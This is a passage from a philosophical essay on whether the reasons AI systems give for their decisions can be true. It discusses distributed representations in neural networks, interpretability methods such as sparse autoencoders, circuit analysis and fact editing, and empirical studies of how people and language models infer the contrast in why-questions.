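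The argument relies heavily on John Searle's claim that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough for understanding. Functionalists, who identify mental states by what those states do, reject that claim. Keshet replies that doing the same things doesn't show that the states mean anything to the system, which is close to what functionalists deny. Keshet also says that sampling plays no part in training. That is true of training on existing text, but developers now also train chatbots on answers sampled from the models. This makes it harder to rule out commitments based on the training method, though it doesn't show that models have them.

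People contradict themselves about promises too. For Brandom's view, the contradiction matters less than what happens when somebody points it out. A chatbot can withdraw or amend what it said, so a user can hold it to its reasons in a limited sense during the conversation. But it has no standing to lose if it says the opposite to the next user.

A company does have standing to lose, and Keshet places responsibility for these systems with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them. The lender's letter commits the lender, whatever is true of its software. The commitment view therefore works best when a person or organisation is committed to the stated reason. It is much less useful when a chatbot gives a reason for recommending a train and nobody has committed to that reason.

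### Reasons that become true later

Holding people to their reasons can also change how they act. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, uses this point to oppose the argument that human decisions are just as opaque as a neural network's. People who make that argument often cite an experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the pictures before asking them to explain their choice. Most participants didn't notice the swap and sincerely explained a choice they had not made.

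Peters notes that when participants later chose between the same faces, they kept picking the one they had given reasons for. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues similarly gave people false feedback about how they had rated a statement about political policy. The resulting change in attitude was still there a week later, especially among people who had given reasons for it. Peters concludes that giving a reason commits people to thinking and acting in line with it, partly because others will criticise them if they don't. Their statements therefore have "forward-looking" truth conditions, and can become more accurate over time.

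A separate program that explains a network's decisions doesn't change how the network makes them. Suppose a network predicts reoffending from ethnicity, but the program's explanation is that it uses age. If age and ethnicity are correlated, the explanation will predict some of the network's decisions, but it will stay wrong until a programmer corrects it. A judge who decided by ethnicity but claimed to use age could start to decide by age. Developers could in principle make the network's decisions match the explanations, but then they could use the simple explanation to make the decisions and wouldn't need the network.

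Peters accepts that nobody can change the past. A participant who said she had chosen a face for its smile was still wrong about her first choice, even if the smile decided her later ones. Her efforts can make a claim about her future choices true, but they can't change why she made the first one. Ana's question was also about the past. Peters also argues that people's stated reasons must be fairly reliable because others rarely accuse them of inconsistency. That is weak evidence, since most of us don't see enough of anyone's decisions to notice inconsistencies.

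Chatbots fall between Peters's two cases. When a chatbot gives a reason, the reason becomes part of the text it uses to generate its next answers, so it could influence them. But unless the software saves the reason, that influence ends with the conversation, while Strandberg's participants kept their new opinions for at least a week.

### Justifying a decision without explaining it

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, would stop looking for the motivating reasons of opaque systems. They think methods such as LIME are supposed to provide these reasons but fail to. LIME in effect draws a straight line that touches a curve at one point, so two applicants refused by the same network can get different explanations of how it works. They argue that people affected by a decision are owed a justification, which normative reasons alone can provide.

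Some who hold this view take an appeal court as their model. A trial judge who used to be a prosecutor may be too favourable to the police, but the appeal judges assess whether the reasons in her written opinion are sound and don't normally investigate her motives. A motive can also explain an action without justifying it. If a man gives blood to find out whether he has an infectious disease, his motive doesn't justify the donation, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone at risk.

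They apply this to Tom, who is low in an automated queue for kidneys and wants to know why. A justification would compare Tom with the other patients on how badly they need a transplant, how likely it is to succeed and how long they could expect to live. "Tom is in the right place because others need a kidney more" is false if the others don't need one more or if need is the wrong standard, and people can find that out without examining the network.

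But Tom can't learn from the sentence whether need put him there, and sometimes the justification depends on that. Babic and colleagues suggest that we may want race never to enter into such decisions, whatever the consequences. To find out whether it did, we would need to know how the system reached its output, and a good case for Tom's place in the queue doesn't show that. They also admit that an appeal court would care if the trial judge had taken a bribe.

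The same difficulty appears in their most extreme example, a queue of 100 in which White patients hold the first 50 places, Black patients hold the rest, and Tom, who is Black, is 57th. They find this order hard to justify, but suggest that someone might try to defend it if a random process like a coin toss had decided every place. That defence works only if the places were random, so Tom would need to know how the system had produced the queue.

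## The view that learned networks leave no fact to report

Tom's question assumes that the system put him 57th for a reason that someone could find and state. If the system is a neural network, there may be no such reason to find. Three ordinary ways of explaining what a program or a person did are hard to apply to systems that learned their behaviour from data.

### Three explanations that stop working

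"It was programmed to" explains why Ana's lender takes off three points for each missed payment, because a person chose that number. Training, rather than a person, sets a network's weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks "aren't built; they're grown". If SmartCredit marks Lucie down for following French film, its programmers may be as surprised as she is. They could say it does this because of its training data, but that is true of everything it does.

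"It followed this rule" is true of the lender because its software contains the rule and calculates with it. A network can behave as a rule describes without containing the rule, just as a falling stone fits the equation for free fall without solving it. When two rules fit the behaviour equally well, the lender followed whichever one its software contains, but a network may contain nothing that makes either rule the one it followed.

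We explain people's actions by saying that one belief and not another led to them, as when we say that the Chancellor taxed sugary drinks to help her husband's company and not to reduce obesity. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that such a claim makes no sense for some networks.

### Clouseau's two beliefs

They start from an assumption that they find in everyday explanations of behaviour, which they call propositional modularity. It has three parts:

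- Beliefs are separate states, so a person can gain or lose one at a time. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and nothing else.
- Each belief has a content, such as *the keys are in the refrigerator*.
- Beliefs cause other beliefs and actions, and a belief can be at work on one occasion and idle on another.

An example about Inspector Clouseau illustrates the last part. The butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. Either belief is enough to infer that the butler is lying. Clouseau might have used only the belief about the train, even though he has known about the hotel for years. On the common-sense view, there is an answer to which belief he used, whether or not anyone can find it out.

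Older models of memory provide such an answer. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A search activates only some nodes, and a researcher can delete one proposition without affecting the rest.

### Network A

Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small neural network, Network A, to judge whether 16 propositions were true. It has 16 input units, one output unit and four hidden units between them. The first eight input units represent an animal and the last eight an attribute.

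| Proposition | Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 00001111 | true |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 00001111 | true |
| Dogs have scales | 11000011 00110000 | false |
| Fish have scales | 11110000 00110000 | true |

Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 16 × 4 + 4 = 68 weights. It also has five biases, which are adjustable numbers added to the summed inputs of the hidden and output units. These 73 numbers store all 16 propositions together.

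When the network judges that dogs have fur, many weights, biases and hidden units take part, and the same ones take part when it judges that cats have fleas. Each weight helps store many propositions, and no part of the network represents just one, so no part could be at work for one proposition while the parts for others are idle. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that "it simply makes no sense to ask" whether the representation of a particular proposition played a causal role, which is a stronger claim than saying that the answer is hard to find.

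The network also judged correctly that cats have legs, which was not among the 16 propositions. On their argument, there is also no fact about whether it relied on "dogs have legs" or on what it had learned about cats.

Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network, Network B, on the same 16 propositions plus "fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the extra proposition would be an extra node. Networks A and B differ in many places, and none of the differences corresponds to the new proposition. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, and so would indefinitely many others. But they say these networks share no feature, describable in units and weights, that would support a general law, whereas people ordinarily assume that everyone who believes that dogs have fur is alike in a way that helps predict what they will do.

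The paper argues only that if human memory works like Network A, then people have no beliefs, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things. It takes no position on whether human memory does work like that. For an AI system, the network is the system itself, so nobody needs to ask whether it is a good model of the mind. But it is still an open question whether a large network mixes up what it stores as thoroughly as Network A does.

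Their argument also concerns only what a network has stored, not what someone feeds into it. If SmartCredit had refused Ana, a tester could change the entry for missed payments and run the network again. So "because she missed two payments" could still be true, if it means only that the entry made the difference. The argument casts doubt on claims such as "because it had learned that people who miss payments default, and not because it had learned that low earners do". It would also apply to the chatbot that recommended the earlier train if the chatbot had learned during training about the delays, but not if the user had pasted in a note about them, because a tester could delete the note.

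### What common sense is committed to

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that common sense assumes something like propositional modularity, and that many networks have no separate part for each proposition. She doesn't think this shows that a stored proposition can't be a cause. To establish that, Ramsey and colleagues would have to show that nothing spread across a network has effects, and they don't try to.

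She draws a comparison with genetics. A single gene causes sickle cell anaemia, but biochemists would probably have no reason to single out the chemical structure that makes up the gene as a unit. The gene still has its own effect. In the same way, a belief could be a separate cause at the level of everyday explanation without being a separate piece of the network.

Egan argues that our common-sense idea of belief includes no view about how beliefs are realised inside us. Children can explain people's behaviour by their beliefs and desires by the time they are about six, and there is no evidence that they have any views on what beliefs are made of. She calls this position minimalism and says that Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, among others, have defended versions of it. Minimalism still requires beliefs to be inner causes. If Martians moved a robot's limbs by remote control, the robot might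 behave exactly like a person, but its behaviour would not come from beliefs of its own.

Egan's argument shows that a belief can be a cause without having its own place in the network, but it doesn't explain what would make it true that Clouseau used one belief and not the other. Geneticists can compare people with and without a gene, and the philosopher Andy Clark proposed a similar comparison for beliefs, which amounts to the but-for test. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing there had been a crash, but would still have dialled without believing that cats have fur. This test doesn't require finding either belief in the network.

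In *Do True Believers Exist?*, a 1991 reply to Clark, Stich objects that the test fails for Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau used only the belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. By Clark's test, the belief about the train would then not count as a cause, even though it was the only one.

This is the problem of overdetermination that arose with Cleo's loan. Halpern's definition of a cause suggests holding fixed the fact that the belief about the hotel was idle, and then removing the belief about the train. Clouseau would then no longer draw the inference. But this repair requires a variable for whether the belief about the hotel was idle, and Network A seems to lack one.

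In the same paper, Stich gives up part of the earlier argument. If common sense is badly wrong about beliefs, it might follow that there are no beliefs, or only that beliefs are very different from what we thought. Which follows depends on how the word "belief" gets its reference. If a word refers only to things that fit nearly everything we say about them, a few mistakes would be enough to mean that beliefs don't exist, and neither does most of what science talks about. If a word can refer to something however wrong we are about it, even phlogiston might exist, as what we now call oxygen. Stich suspects that our intuitions about reference don't settle such cases, so that "there are no beliefs" is neither true nor false, but he admits that he lacks the data to show this.

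If he is right, "it refused her because it believed she would default" might be neither true nor false, even for someone who knew everything about the network. The problem would then be the word "believed", and people could avoid it by rewording the claim.

### Separate states in a large network

Ramsey and colleagues considered whether a belief is a pattern of activation, meaning the values that the hidden units take for a given input. When Network A judges that dogs have fur, its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. They replied that beliefs last (you have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials), but a network has only one pattern at a time. They also didn't think a belief could be a lasting disposition to produce a pattern, because all the dispositions depend on the same weights, and nothing makes one active and another idle.

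Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, allows that a system could have both standing attitudes, in its weights, and attitudes active at a given moment, in its activations. I think this division answers much of the objection, since a "because" statement about one occasion needs only the active states to be separate. If a pattern for "the train is out of service" appeared while Clouseau was drawing his inference, and no pattern for "the hotel is closed" did, that would settle which belief he used, however he had stored them.

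Network A has only four hidden units, and its pattern doesn't divide into parts in any obvious way. Patterns in larger networks do seem to divide into parts. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used sparse auto-encoders on their model Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse auto-encoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each pattern of activation as a combination of a few features from a large stock. The largest had 34 million features, but only about 100 were active at a time. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively.

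Ramsey and colleagues conceded in 1990 that their argument would be "seriously undermined" if someone found a hidden system of separate codes in networks like theirs. Sparse features are the best candidate so far for such codes, but most of them seem to stand for concepts rather than propositions. Chalmers points out that the concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It also matters whether the system treats a proposition as a goal or only as a prediction. The features are also not very precise, since other bridges can activate the one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

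Researchers have also tried to change one stored fact at a time. Kevin Meng and colleagues found which layer of the language model GPT-J mattered most when the model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Retraining around that layer can make the model say "Rome" and advise people to fly there to see the tower. The edit resembles Henry losing a single belief, but it seems to change something narrower, because the edited model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", though a person with the new belief would.

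Chalmers proposes a long-term project, thought logging, in which a second system would list a model's propositional attitudes as they change. A propositional attitude is a state such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. The log of a chess program might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. An extended version, reason logging, would also link each attitude to the earlier ones that played a substantial part in forming it. A reason log for Clouseau would record which of his beliefs he used.

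He expects the project to take decades. To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, he allows for generalised attitudes that don't require a mind, so even a thermostat can have a goal. That makes it easier for a log entry to be true, but we would learn less from a true entry about whether the system recognised anything as a reason.

### Neurons as reasons of different strengths

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, offer their method as a first step towards Chalmers's goal. It treats each neuron (another word for a unit) as a reason for or against various propositions, and calculates how strong a reason it is. They run the network on a set of cases and record the neuron's activation in each. They then use the activations to update the probabilities of the cases, multiplying each probability by e raised to the power of the activation and rescaling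 so that the total is 1. The neuron's strength as a reason for a proposition A is

strength = ½ × log (odds of A after the update ÷ odds of A before it)

Suppose two of four equally likely loan applicants have missed payments. A neuron has an activation of 2 for those two and 0 for the others. The odds that an applicant has missed payments rise from 1:1 to e²:1, or about 7.4:1, so the neuron's strength as a reason for "this applicant has missed payments" is ½ × log(e²) = 1. A neuron with the same activation in all four cases would have a strength of 0. For a group of neurons, the method adds their activations in each case.

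Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the method on networks of several kinds:

- **Handwritten digits.** In a network that was more than 99 per cent accurate, they reversed the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against the correct digit. The network then gave a different answer every time, for every digit except 1. Making it give a particular wrong answer was harder, and worked about 60 per cent of the time for seven of the ten digits.
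- **Film reviews.** In a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, they changed ten values in the last layer, chosen by their strengths as reasons for or against a positive verdict. This turned 97.9 per cent of the correct "positive" verdicts into "negative" ones. The opposite change worked 98.6 per cent of the time.
- **Income.** Networks used census data from Alabama to predict whether people earned more than a certain amount. Training them to have equally strong reasons for men and women improved one measure of fairness at each of two thresholds, with no loss of accuracy.

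They also trained a digit network to have stronger reasons for the right answers, and it became harder to fool. At one level of deliberately misleading noise, it was right 44.6 per cent of the time, compared with 27.1 per cent for a network with ordinary training.

Ramsey and colleagues said that each part of Network A bears on many propositions. The method allows for this, and a researcher can use it to measure how strongly a neuron bears on each proposition instead of asking which one it stands for. The experiments that changed the activations also show that the neurons affected the output.

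However, the method doesn't identify which *stored* belief was at work. It also can't distinguish between propositions that are true in the same cases. If the two applicants who missed payments were also the only two who followed French film, the neuron would have a strength of 1 for both propositions. The underlying theory identifies a proposition with the set of cases in which it is true, so within these four cases they count as the same proposition. To tell them apart, Lucie's bank would need to include people who follow French film and have never missed a payment.

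### Believing and merely accepting

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that looking inside a model can establish what attitudes it has. One method they question is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict, for example, whether the sentence the model is reading is true. If the probe does well, researchers infer that the model represents truth. But the probe might do equally well by detecting what most experts believe, since nearly all sentences would get the same label either way.

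They worry mainly that a model might accept a proposition without believing it. The philosopher Michael Bratman uses "accept" to mean treating a proposition as good enough to act on. A belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with the stakes. Both affect what a system does, and both have to be reasonably consistent, so a probe may not distinguish them. In people, we distinguish them by changing the evidence or the stakes and seeing how the person acts.

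Friedman and Duede want researchers to do the same with language models, by varying the prompt, the tools the model can use, how much of the conversation it can see, and its training and standing instructions. They compare this with research on electric fish. Biologists had mapped how the fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body, but they had to watch the fish hunt to learn that prey produce much narrower signals. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

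A tester might tell the chatbot that recommended the earlier train that the user will miss a flight if the train is late, or give it records showing that the later train is usually on time. If the stakes alone changed whether the model treated the delays as a fact, it had probably only accepted, rather than believed, that the train often runs late. The delays could still have led to the recommendation, so this evidence bears more on whether "it believed the train runs late" is true than on whether the delays made a difference.

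### More than one explanation of the same network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what networks do in terms of their inner workings. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation of a network would pass the field's tests if researchers agreed on what to explain and what counts as a good explanation. They used networks small enough to check a very large number of explanations.

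One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed in several ways. One is to check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then combine the results. Another is to check whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is.

They first looked for circuits, parts of a network that do a particular job, like the one Anthropic researchers traced for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had an average of about 536 interpretations as a sequence of logical steps, for a total of more than 45,000. They then started with two methods of computing XOR and looked for each in the network. They found both, in 159 places altogether, and changing the network's inner states had the effects expected under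 each method.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. Méloux and colleagues count these explanations as incompatible because they give different algorithms, or different locations for the same algorithm, in answer to the same question. By contrast, the experts on the road death gave different explanations in answer to different questions.

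Later work suggests that larger networks have the same problem too. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour to within a small error. A large network has so many possible circuits that some are bound to produce almost the same result, and a small difference doesn't change a decision that wasn't close. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters that had different parts but were functionally interchangeable. In those models, a claim about what the circuit does could be true even if there were no single answer to which parts do it.

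Sometimes several explanations remain only because nobody has run enough tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two inner units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. The candidate explanations are that A produces the output, that B does, or that both do. I have worked out what each predicts.

| Test | Network's output | If A does the work | If B does the work | If both do |
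|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, A forced to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, B forced to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first two tests can't separate the three explanations, and preferring the simplest would rule out the right one. The last two tests leave only the explanation that cites both units. The output was overdetermined, like Cleo's refusal, so there was a fact to report all along. But in a large network, a backup pathway may work only in some contexts, and nobody yet knows which tests would be enough. More tests may not always help, since the 159 explanations of the XOR network had already passed tests of this kind.

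### Whether several explanations leave room for truth

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think each network has a single correct explanation, which they call its ur-explanation. It consists of the computations the network performs on what it has learned to represent. A proposed explanation is faithful if the values it predicts at every layer closely match the network's own. This is stricter than requiring a circuit to give the right output with the rest of the network removed.

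They support this with a version of the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism, which holds that scientific theories predict so well that it would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. Likewise, they argue, networks could hardly do so well on new data unless they had captured real structure in the world, and an explanation could hardly predict a network's activations at every layer unless it were close to the ur-explanation. This is a good argument that a network has structure to find. It is a less convincing argument that only one description fits that structure, because if two descriptions predicted equally well, it would support both equally.

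Méloux and colleagues also consider giving up the demand for a single explanation. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which make the same predictions but seem to describe different underlying things. If people want explanations only to predict and control a network, any explanation that lets them do so is good enough. An engineer might accept that, but it doesn't tell Ana whether what the lender told her was true.

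I think whether a "because" statement can still be true or false depends on what it is about. When the inputs to the XOR network are 1 and 0, its output is 1 *because the second input is 0*, since the output would have been 0 if the second input had also been 1. This holds for all 85 circuits, because each gives the same outputs as the whole network. But "because it first worked out that at least one input was 1" is right on some of the explanations and wrong on others. If no further test could decide between them, the most natural conclusion is that this statement is neither true nor false, though it could be true relative to a particular explanation.

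Lucie's question about French film is about an input, so it can have an answer even if SmartCredit has thousands of equally good explanations. By contrast, a chatbot might say that it compared the departure times before it considered the delays. Unless it did so in writing, that is a claim about its inner steps, and there may be no fact about which came first.

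## Whether the intended question can be identified

A reporter supposedly asked the American bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied, "Because that's where the money is." This explains why he robbed banks rather than shops, but the reporter wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. Sutton denied saying it. According to Snopes' *Willie Sutton* (2008), he thought a reporter had made the line up, and its earliest known printing is in a Californian newspaper from March 1952. His memoir does answer the question people meant: "Because I enjoyed it. I loved it."

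If a "because" statement is true or false only relative to a contrast, the truth of Sutton's line depends on which contrast is used. It is true relative to his own contrast, robbing banks rather than other places, provided he chose banks for the money, but false relative to the reporter's, robbing banks rather than not robbing at all, since most people know where the money is and don't rob banks. Van Fraassen lets the context fix the contrast class, but here two people in the same conversation have different contrasts in mind. Judging the answer requires knowing what the reporter was asking, which the reporter didn't spell out.

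### True answers to the wrong question

An answer like Sutton's can mislead as badly as a false one, but it needs a different correction. Suppose a chatbot recommends the earlier train and the user asks, "Why the earlier train?" In the first two of the three possible replies in the table, the stated fact is true and led to the choice described.

| Reply | If the user meant "rather than the later train" | If the user meant "rather than driving" |
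|---|---|---|
| "The later one often runs late" | true | true, but answers another question |
| "Parking in town is expensive" | true, but answers another question | true |
| "The later one has been cancelled" (it hasn't) | false | false |

The third reply is false whatever the user meant. Each of the other two correctly answers one question but may mislead a user who meant the other. For example, someone who was thinking of driving might take the reply about delays to mean that the chatbot never considered the car.

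Philosophers who deny that context affects truth would call both of the first two replies true without qualification. Lipton's example makes this harder to accept. His taste for contemporary plays might explain why he went to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it doesn't explain why he went out that evening. So a reason can explain why someone did one thing rather than another without explaining why they did it at all.

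An auditor needs evidence of what the asker meant that doesn't come from the answer. If the auditor accepted any stated reason that fit some contrast, the speaker could choose the question after giving the answer. For example, the lender that told Ana about her missed payments could say it took her to be asking why it hadn't approved her, whatever she had said about Ben.

### How people guess the contrast

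Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, tested how people work out an unstated foil. They wrote 15 three-sentence vignettes, with three variations on each of five scenarios. In one, Frank would like the room to be cooler, and the air conditioning would cool it better than an open window. Sally opens the window, and someone asks why. The asker might be wondering why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, or why she acted and Frank didn't.

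The 200 participants were in four groups of about 50, and everyone read all 15 vignettes. One group saw the why-question and chose which of three contrasts the asker had in mind. The other three groups didn't see the question. One of them chose what could happen next, before learning what Sally did. The other two learned what she did, then one chose the alternative closest to it and the other chose what could have happened instead. Besch and Gerstenberg then compared how often each group picked each of the 45 options.

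| What the group judged | Correlation with the foil people attributed to the asker | Share of the variation it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| What could have happened instead | 0.82 | 67% |
| What was closest to the actual event | 0.62 | 37% |
| What could happen next | 0.58 | 33% |

The proposed explanation is that people consider what an asker would find surprising once the outcome is known. Before Sally does anything, Frank seems like someone who might act. After she opens the window, she evidently cares about the heat too, and it is surprising that she didn't use the air conditioning.

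The three judgments overlapped a good deal. Judgments of what could happen next and of what could have happened instead had a correlation of 0.86, so their effects are hard to separate. In an analysis of individual choices, judgments of what could have happened instead again predicted best, and judgments of what could happen next predicted worse than treating the three options as equally likely. I suspect the first kind predicted best partly because asking what could have happened instead is very close to asking for the foil.

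The questions also had no real asker, so the experiment can show which foil people attribute to an asker but not whether they are right. If six in ten readers think the asker meant the air conditioning, that is a reasonable guess about the next person who asks, but the other four would have answered a different question.

### Language models on the same task

In 2021, *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* stated that people can identify an unstated foil from context, but that doing so is challenging for AI systems. Besch and Gerstenberg gave their vignettes to four language models and sampled each model's choice 50 times per vignette. They counted how often a model's most common choice matched the most common human choice. They also calculated the cross-entropy between the two sets of choices, which is lower when the model's choices are distributed similarly to people's.

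| Model | Matches with the most common human choice | Mean cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 of 15 | 1.65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 15 | 1.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 of 15 | 2.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 15 | 2.63 |

Guessing at random among three options would give about 5 matches, so Qwen2.5-7B did no better than chance. The cross-entropy scores, where lower is better, are worse than the matches suggest. When Besch and Gerstenberg compared one half of the human participants with the other, the score was 0.86. A program that chose all three options equally often would score ln 3, or about 1.10, and all four models scored higher than that.

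Llama-3.1-70B could do badly on cross-entropy and well on the other measure if it gave nearly the same answer every time to questions on which people were divided. Cross-entropy heavily penalises a model for almost never choosing an option that many people chose. Outside the experiment, a chatbot that nearly always settles on the same contrast when people disagree about it may not ask the user which one she means.

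The models' choices of foil were also only loosely related to their own judgments of what could have happened instead. Those judgments accounted for 37 per cent of the variation in GPT-5.2's choices and 31 per cent in Llama's, compared with 67 per cent for people. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that the models don't infer foils as people do. However, each model had to answer with a single letter, so it couldn't reason in writing first. GPT-5.2 dates from 2025, and newer models may well do better.

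The study doesn't test whether a model answers the question it inferred. A model might pick "rather than turning on the air conditioning" from the list and then explain in its own words that Sally was hot, which explains why she did something but not why she opened the window instead. Another model might pick the wrong foil and still give an answer long enough to cover the right one. The vignettes are also about what people did. A chatbot that explains its own recommendation has to identify the user's contrast and get its own reasons right, and a high score on this task is evidence only that it can identify the contrast.

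The participants also had preset options, whereas a chatbot has to come up with the possible foils itself. In speech, people can stress "Sally" or "window" to show what they are asking about, but a typed question usually carries no stress.

### An agent with its alternatives written down

The intended question is easier to identify when a system contains an explicit list of what it could have done. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies programs built from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The programmer writes a tree of goals whose branches are the different ways of achieving each goal, and the agent chooses among the branches according to what it believes and prefers.

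In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen, which requires a staff card. It can get better coffee from Ann's office if she is in, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. It fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. If someone asks, "Why did you get your own card?", the full explanation has six parts:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had a card of its own.
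- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred using its own card to using a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

Winikoff uses the contrast in a question to filter the full explanation. If the question is why the AI got its own card *rather than a colleague's*, only two parts of the explanation remain: the AI had its own card, and it preferred to use that card. The other parts drop out because they would have been the same with either card.

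When a question states no foil, the program works out the answer for every foil the tree allows and combines the answers. In the coffee example this brings back all six parts, since one possible foil is going to the shop. The asker gets the answer to her question mixed with answers to questions she didn't ask, and has to work out which is which.

Winikoff compared the lengths of full and contrastive explanations on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once the full explanation had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length while the full one kept growing.

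People preferred shorter explanations in only some scenarios. Winikoff analysed responses from 104 people, who saw three scenarios with a pancake-making robot and three with a search-and-rescue drone. Some received full explanations, some received shorter, contrastive ones, and some received none. At the end, everyone compared the two kinds of explanation for each scenario. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant difference in the remaining two. People who had received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who had received full ones. Their median trust scores, out of 5, were 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the quality of the explanations.

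Giving an explanation was not clearly better than giving none. In two scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who were given none. Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may lower confidence. The full explanations in those two scenarios fit the facts participants were given, so a drop in confidence is poor evidence that a stated reason is false.

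Those were also the two scenarios in which people preferred the full explanation to the contrastive one. In the first, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula and says, "I did this because I have a spatula." This contrastive answer explains why the robot didn't toss the pancake in the air, but leaves out that the first side was ready. Winikoff thinks participants may not have had tossing in mind. If so, the robot, like Sutton, answered a different question from the one people had.

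In the second, the drone has agreed to guide a rescue worker but flies towards a charging station because its battery is low. Its contrastive explanation was that it did this "instead of charging the battery" because it was not yet at the station. I'd guess most people wanted to know why it wasn't guiding the rescue worker. The drone stated its foil, but that doesn't help if the asker had a different one in mind.

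### When the asker states the contrast

Winikoff recommends letting users specify the foil, and Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people may need to do so when they ask chatbots why-questions. Some users already specify the foil when questioning other programs. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), Benjamin Krarup and colleagues collected 168 questions users asked about the output of a planning program, which works out a series of actions to reach a goal. Of these, 151 were contrastive why-questions about particular decisions in the plan, and a "significant proportion" named the action the user had expected instead.

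Those users probably had a plan of their own to compare with the program's. Lucie has nothing similar to compare with her credit score of 550. She could ask why it wasn't 700, but she has no particular reason to choose that number. *Explainable AI* (2017) had already warned that getting a contrast case from an observer may not be easy.

A user can also name an alternative that the system never considered. Winikoff's program accepts only alternatives that appear in the agent's tree as options at the point of choice, but a chatbot has no such tree. If a user asks why it recommended the train rather than the ferry, "because the ferry is slower" may be a good comparison of the two even if the ferry had no effect on the recommendation.

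Even a well-chosen foil doesn't settle what kind of reason the asker wants, which van Fraassen calls the relevance relation. Joo, Yousif and Keil (2020), in *Implicit questions shape information preferences*, asked 100 adults whether various why-questions were really asking how something came about or what it was for. The answer was "what for" 95 per cent of the time for artifacts, such as a baking tool full of holes, and 86 per cent of the time for features of animals. For things like pointy rocks, 87 per cent of the answers were "how". So people also infer the relevance relation from context, using the kind of thing the question is about.

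It is less obvious what people will assume about an AI system, which is an artifact that also seems to act. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) had 54 people explain what vehicles did in 14 driving scenarios, and 382 others rate the explanations. The raters judged explanations in terms of purpose to be significantly better than those about how things could have gone differently. The more an explanation seemed to be about purpose, the better they tended to rate it. People also referred to mental states as often for self-driving cars as for human drivers.

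Suppose a self-driving car stops at a crossing, and a passenger asks why it stopped rather than driving on. "Because pedestrians were crossing" and "to avoid hitting them" both answer that question, but one can be true while the other is false. Both are true if the car estimates the harm from each possible move and chooses the least harmful. If the car simply stops whenever something is in its lane, only the first is true, and "to avoid hitting them" describes only what its engineers wanted.

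The passenger can say which kind of answer she wants, but she can't tell whether an answer of the second kind is true without knowing how her car decides.

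## Whether choices change when the cited facts change

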